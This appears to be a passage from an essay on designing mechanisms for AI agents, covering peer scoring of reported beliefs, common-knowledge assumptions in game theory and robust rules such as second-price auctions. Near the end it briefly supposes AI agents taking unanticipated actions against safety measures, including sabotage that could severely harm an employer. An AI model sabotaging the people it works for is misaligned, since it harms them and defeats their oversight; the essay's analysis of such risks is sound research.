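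The designer can also be wrong about the beliefs on her list. Suppose an agent of type H believes its co-player is H with probability *q*, instead of 2/3, and expects it to be honest. The agent expects to get 1/9 + 2*q*/3 for reporting H and 2*q* − 1 for reporting L, so it will lie if *q* is above 5/6. An agent that is 90% sure its co-player is H would therefore claim to be L, and the designer would then recommend 0 even when the state is 1. In effect, the agent picks the belief on the list that is nearest to its own. The scheme therefore tolerates small errors in the listed beliefs, but the designer can't detect large ones from the reports.

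Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If agent 1 always reports L, agent 2 does best by always reporting H, because it gets 1/9 instead of −1. And if agent 2 always reports H, agent 1 does best by always reporting L. The designer then recommends 0 every time and succeeds half the time, no more often than without the scheme. Bergemann and colleagues leave the search for mechanisms that exclude every bad equilibrium to future work.

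### What the agents are never asked

The designer learns each agent's type from the agents' reports, but not what kind of world produces the states and signals, because Bergemann and colleagues assume that she and the agents already agree about most of this. They all use the same finite list of states and agree on the *information structure*, which gives the chance of every signal for each state and each combination of types. No agent rules out anything that the designer would consider possible if she knew that agent's type.

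Agents can still disagree about how likely the states are. Suppose a barometer falls before 80% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. After it falls, an agent that had put the chance of rain at 50% raises it to 73%, and one that had put it at 20% raises it to 40%. Both multiply their odds of rain by 8/3, the ratio of 80% to 30%.

An agent that suspects the barometer is broken doubts the information structure, so it has no type in this model. The designer could include such an agent by using Savage's device and adding the barometer's condition to the state. "Rain" would become "rain, barometer working" and "rain, barometer broken", and agents could assign any probabilities to these states. But everyone would then have to agree on how often a broken barometer falls.

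The framework can therefore include a second-order belief if the designer has written the competing laws into her list of states, but not a doubt about whether the list is complete. An agent that has thought of tornadoes when the designer hasn't would have no way to report that possibility, however much she paid for honest reports.

### Three readings of an AI agent's preferences

All this assumes that AI agents have preferences and beliefs, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest three ways to understand that assumption. On a literal reading, an agent's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. On a metaphorical reading, they are as-if preferences that summarize its stable choices. As evidence for the metaphorical reading, Bergemann and colleagues cite consistency tests like those in Hadfield and Koh's survey, and a 2025 study in which larger models' choices fitted utility functions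 better. On a normative reading, preferences are a standard of coherence. Strong systems that compete in markets should come to meet this standard, since others could make Dutch books against them if they didn't.

These arguments are mostly about preferences and give less support to belief hierarchies. A system could make consistent choices among goods without having a stable view of what another system thinks about it. The danger of a Dutch book gives an agent a reason to make its beliefs consistent, but not to make them accurate or to have many levels of them. On the metaphorical reading, the designer has no grounds for attributing to the system a level of belief that never affects a choice.

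The score works by adding to the agent's utility, as a payment does for a person. But *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that training can change an AI system's utility function in response to its behaviour, which most economic models don't allow. A large reward in training might therefore change the agent's goals instead of outweighing them. Once the agent is in use, it may receive no further rewards.

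### Whether the model itself can be common knowledge

Each agent in the scoring example works out its best report from the table of states and types, and expects its co-player to use the same table. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Economists usually assume that their models are common knowledge. But the statements inside a model are about events, such as rain or a co-player's type, not about the model itself.

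Aumann argued in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976) that this assumption loses no generality. He modelled a person's knowledge by grouping together the states she can't tell apart. She knows whatever is true in every state of the group that contains the actual state. Suppose the only states are "rain" and "dry", and Ann has read a perfect forecast but Bob hasn't. Ann has two groups of one state each, and Bob has one group of two. If the groups are common knowledge, Bob knows that Ann knows whether it will rain.

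But what if Bob isn't sure that she has read the forecast? Aumann's answer was that a state should describe everything relevant, including how each person gets information. With four states instead of two, Bob's doubt becomes an ordinary doubt about the state:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has read the forecast | Ann knows it will rain | Ann knows it will be dry |
| Ann hasn't read it | Ann doesn't know | Ann doesn't know |

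Bob can't tell any of the four states apart. The groups are again common knowledge, so Ann now knows about Bob's doubt. If she might not know about it, the modeller adds more states. The argument is sound if this process ends in a complete description.

*Information and Meta Information* (Gilboa, 1988) showed that a model can contain the statement "this model is common knowledge". Adding the statement seems to create a new model, which would then need the same statement added to it. Gilboa relied on the fact that when something is common knowledge, everyone's knowing this is common knowledge too. Assuming that a model is common knowledge is therefore coherent, though this doesn't show that the assumption is true of any particular group of agents.

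Aumann later defined each state as a complete and consistent list of sentences about the facts and about who knows what. He argued that the natural way to group these states is necessarily common knowledge. Heifetz (1999), in *How canonical is the canonical model?*, showed that many other groupings fit the same sentences equally well, as many as there are sets of real numbers. A modeller who assumes that one of these groupings is common knowledge is therefore assuming more than the sentences imply.

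### Why knowledge has no universal space

Mertens and Zamir's result suggests a way to finish Aumann's process for probabilities. In the universal type space, a type is a hierarchy of beliefs, so no agent can be unsure which beliefs go with which type. Heifetz and Samet proved that no universal space exists for knowledge. If there are at least two people and two possible facts, no model of what people know is large enough to contain all the others.

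The difference arises because probability is continuous in a way that knowledge is not. Suppose someone has chosen a number, and all you know is that it is a whole number. You know that it is below some limit, but there is no particular limit that you know it is below. If you assign probabilities instead, and are certain that the number is finite, the probability you give to "at most *n*" must approach 1 as *n* grows. An agent's probabilities about all the finite levels of a hierarchy therefore determine its probabilities about the whole hierarchy, but its knowledge of the finite levels does not determine its knowledge of the whole.

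Heifetz and Samet make the point with a coin and two drinkers. At each level, a drinker is either sober and able to tell something, or drunk and unable to. If he is sober at level 0, he knows how the coin landed. If he is sober at level 1, he knows whether the other was sober at level 0, and so on. Each drinker stays drunk at every finite level from some point on. From that point, he can't rule out that the other lasted longer, so he can't learn at any finite level whether the other's last stretch of drunkenness began at an odd or an even level. This leaves something new for him to know or not know at the first level after all the finite ones, and the other may then be unsure whether he knows it.

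The construction can continue through ever larger infinities. Heifetz and Samet define a model's *rank* as the length of the longest description of knowledge that adds anything new, and show that a model fits only into models of equal or higher rank. Since they can build a model of any rank, no model is large enough for all the others to fit into it. *Hierarchies of knowledge* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) constructs a standard model for each height, and there is no greatest height. Aumann's process of adding to the states therefore has no final stage for knowledge.

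Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem because their agents assign probabilities. The problem wouldn't necessarily return if agents broke the rules of probability, since universal spaces also exist for other kinds of belief if they are continuous.

In *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, Fukuda (2021) proposes a stricter test, in which agents can have beliefs about the rule that assigns beliefs to states. The agents pass if, in every state, each of them is certain what beliefs the rule gives to the others.

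If beliefs are knowledge, and so can't be false, agents pass only if they all know exactly the same things. Ann and Bob fail in the two-state example, because if Bob knew that Ann knew it would rain, he would know it too. If beliefs can be false, agents who pass may believe different things, but whatever they all believe must already be common belief. The two agents in the scoring example also fail, because an agent of type L is certain that the state is 0 and its co-player doesn't know this.

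Passing the test requires more than knowing the model in economists' usual sense. Both agents in the scoring example could know the whole table of states and types, and fail only because neither can always tell which row is true. But Fukuda also shows that one common prediction doesn't require agents to pass. An action is *strictly dominated* if another action is better whatever the other agents do. Game theorists often predict behaviour by removing such actions, then removing any that have become dominated as a result, and so on. Fukuda proves that agents will choose only from the remaining actions if they reason consistently, are certain of their own strategies and beliefs, and commonly believe that everyone is rational, even if they don't know how anybody else's beliefs arise.

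### Rules that depend less on beliefs

In *robust mechanism design*, which Bergemann and Morris developed in a 2005 paper, the designer looks for rules that work whatever agents believe about one another. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, has such rules. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. If her rival bids $80, she wins by bidding $100 and pays $80, and a higher bid wouldn't change the price. If he bids $120, she could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding $100 is at least as good as any other bid in both cases, so the designer doesn't need to know what she expects him to do. If the winner paid her own bid, she would bid less than $100, and how much less would depend on what she expected him to bid.

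Peer scoring isn't robust in this way, because an agent's best report depends on exactly how likely it thinks each co-player type is. Bergemann and colleagues write that they would like mechanisms for AI agents that don't depend on such details, and most of their examples with several agents make little use of higher-order beliefs.

In one of these, two agents see the state, which is now a number, and each chooses a number. The designer wants both choices to equal the state, but each agent wants its choice to differ from the state by a private bias. In a simple version, everyone knows that the biases are exactly opposite, but the designer doesn't know their size. Suppose they are +2 and −2. Without rewards or fines, one agent chooses 2 too much and the other 2 too little. If the designer fines each agent 4.5 times the squared difference between their choices, both move to within 0.2 of the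 state. The same fine would reduce the errors from opposite biases of any size by 90%, and a larger fine would reduce them further.

The designer no longer needs a table of what each agent believes about the other. Instead, she makes a stronger assumption about the world that produced the agents, namely that everyone knows how their two biases are related. If both biases were +2, the agents would choose the same wrong number and pay no fine. Bergemann and colleagues allow more complicated relations than exact opposites, but the relation must still be common knowledge.

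Other robust methods deal with uncertainty about what an agent can do, and UK AISI asks whether they could protect safety measures against actions that nobody anticipated. Bergemann and colleagues' designer doesn't face this problem, because her list includes every action an agent might have. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that when an employer doesn't know which actions a worker can take, the best contract is linear, such as a fixed share of what the worker produces. UK AISI points out that this result assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer, and it doesn't want to assume that about AI agents.
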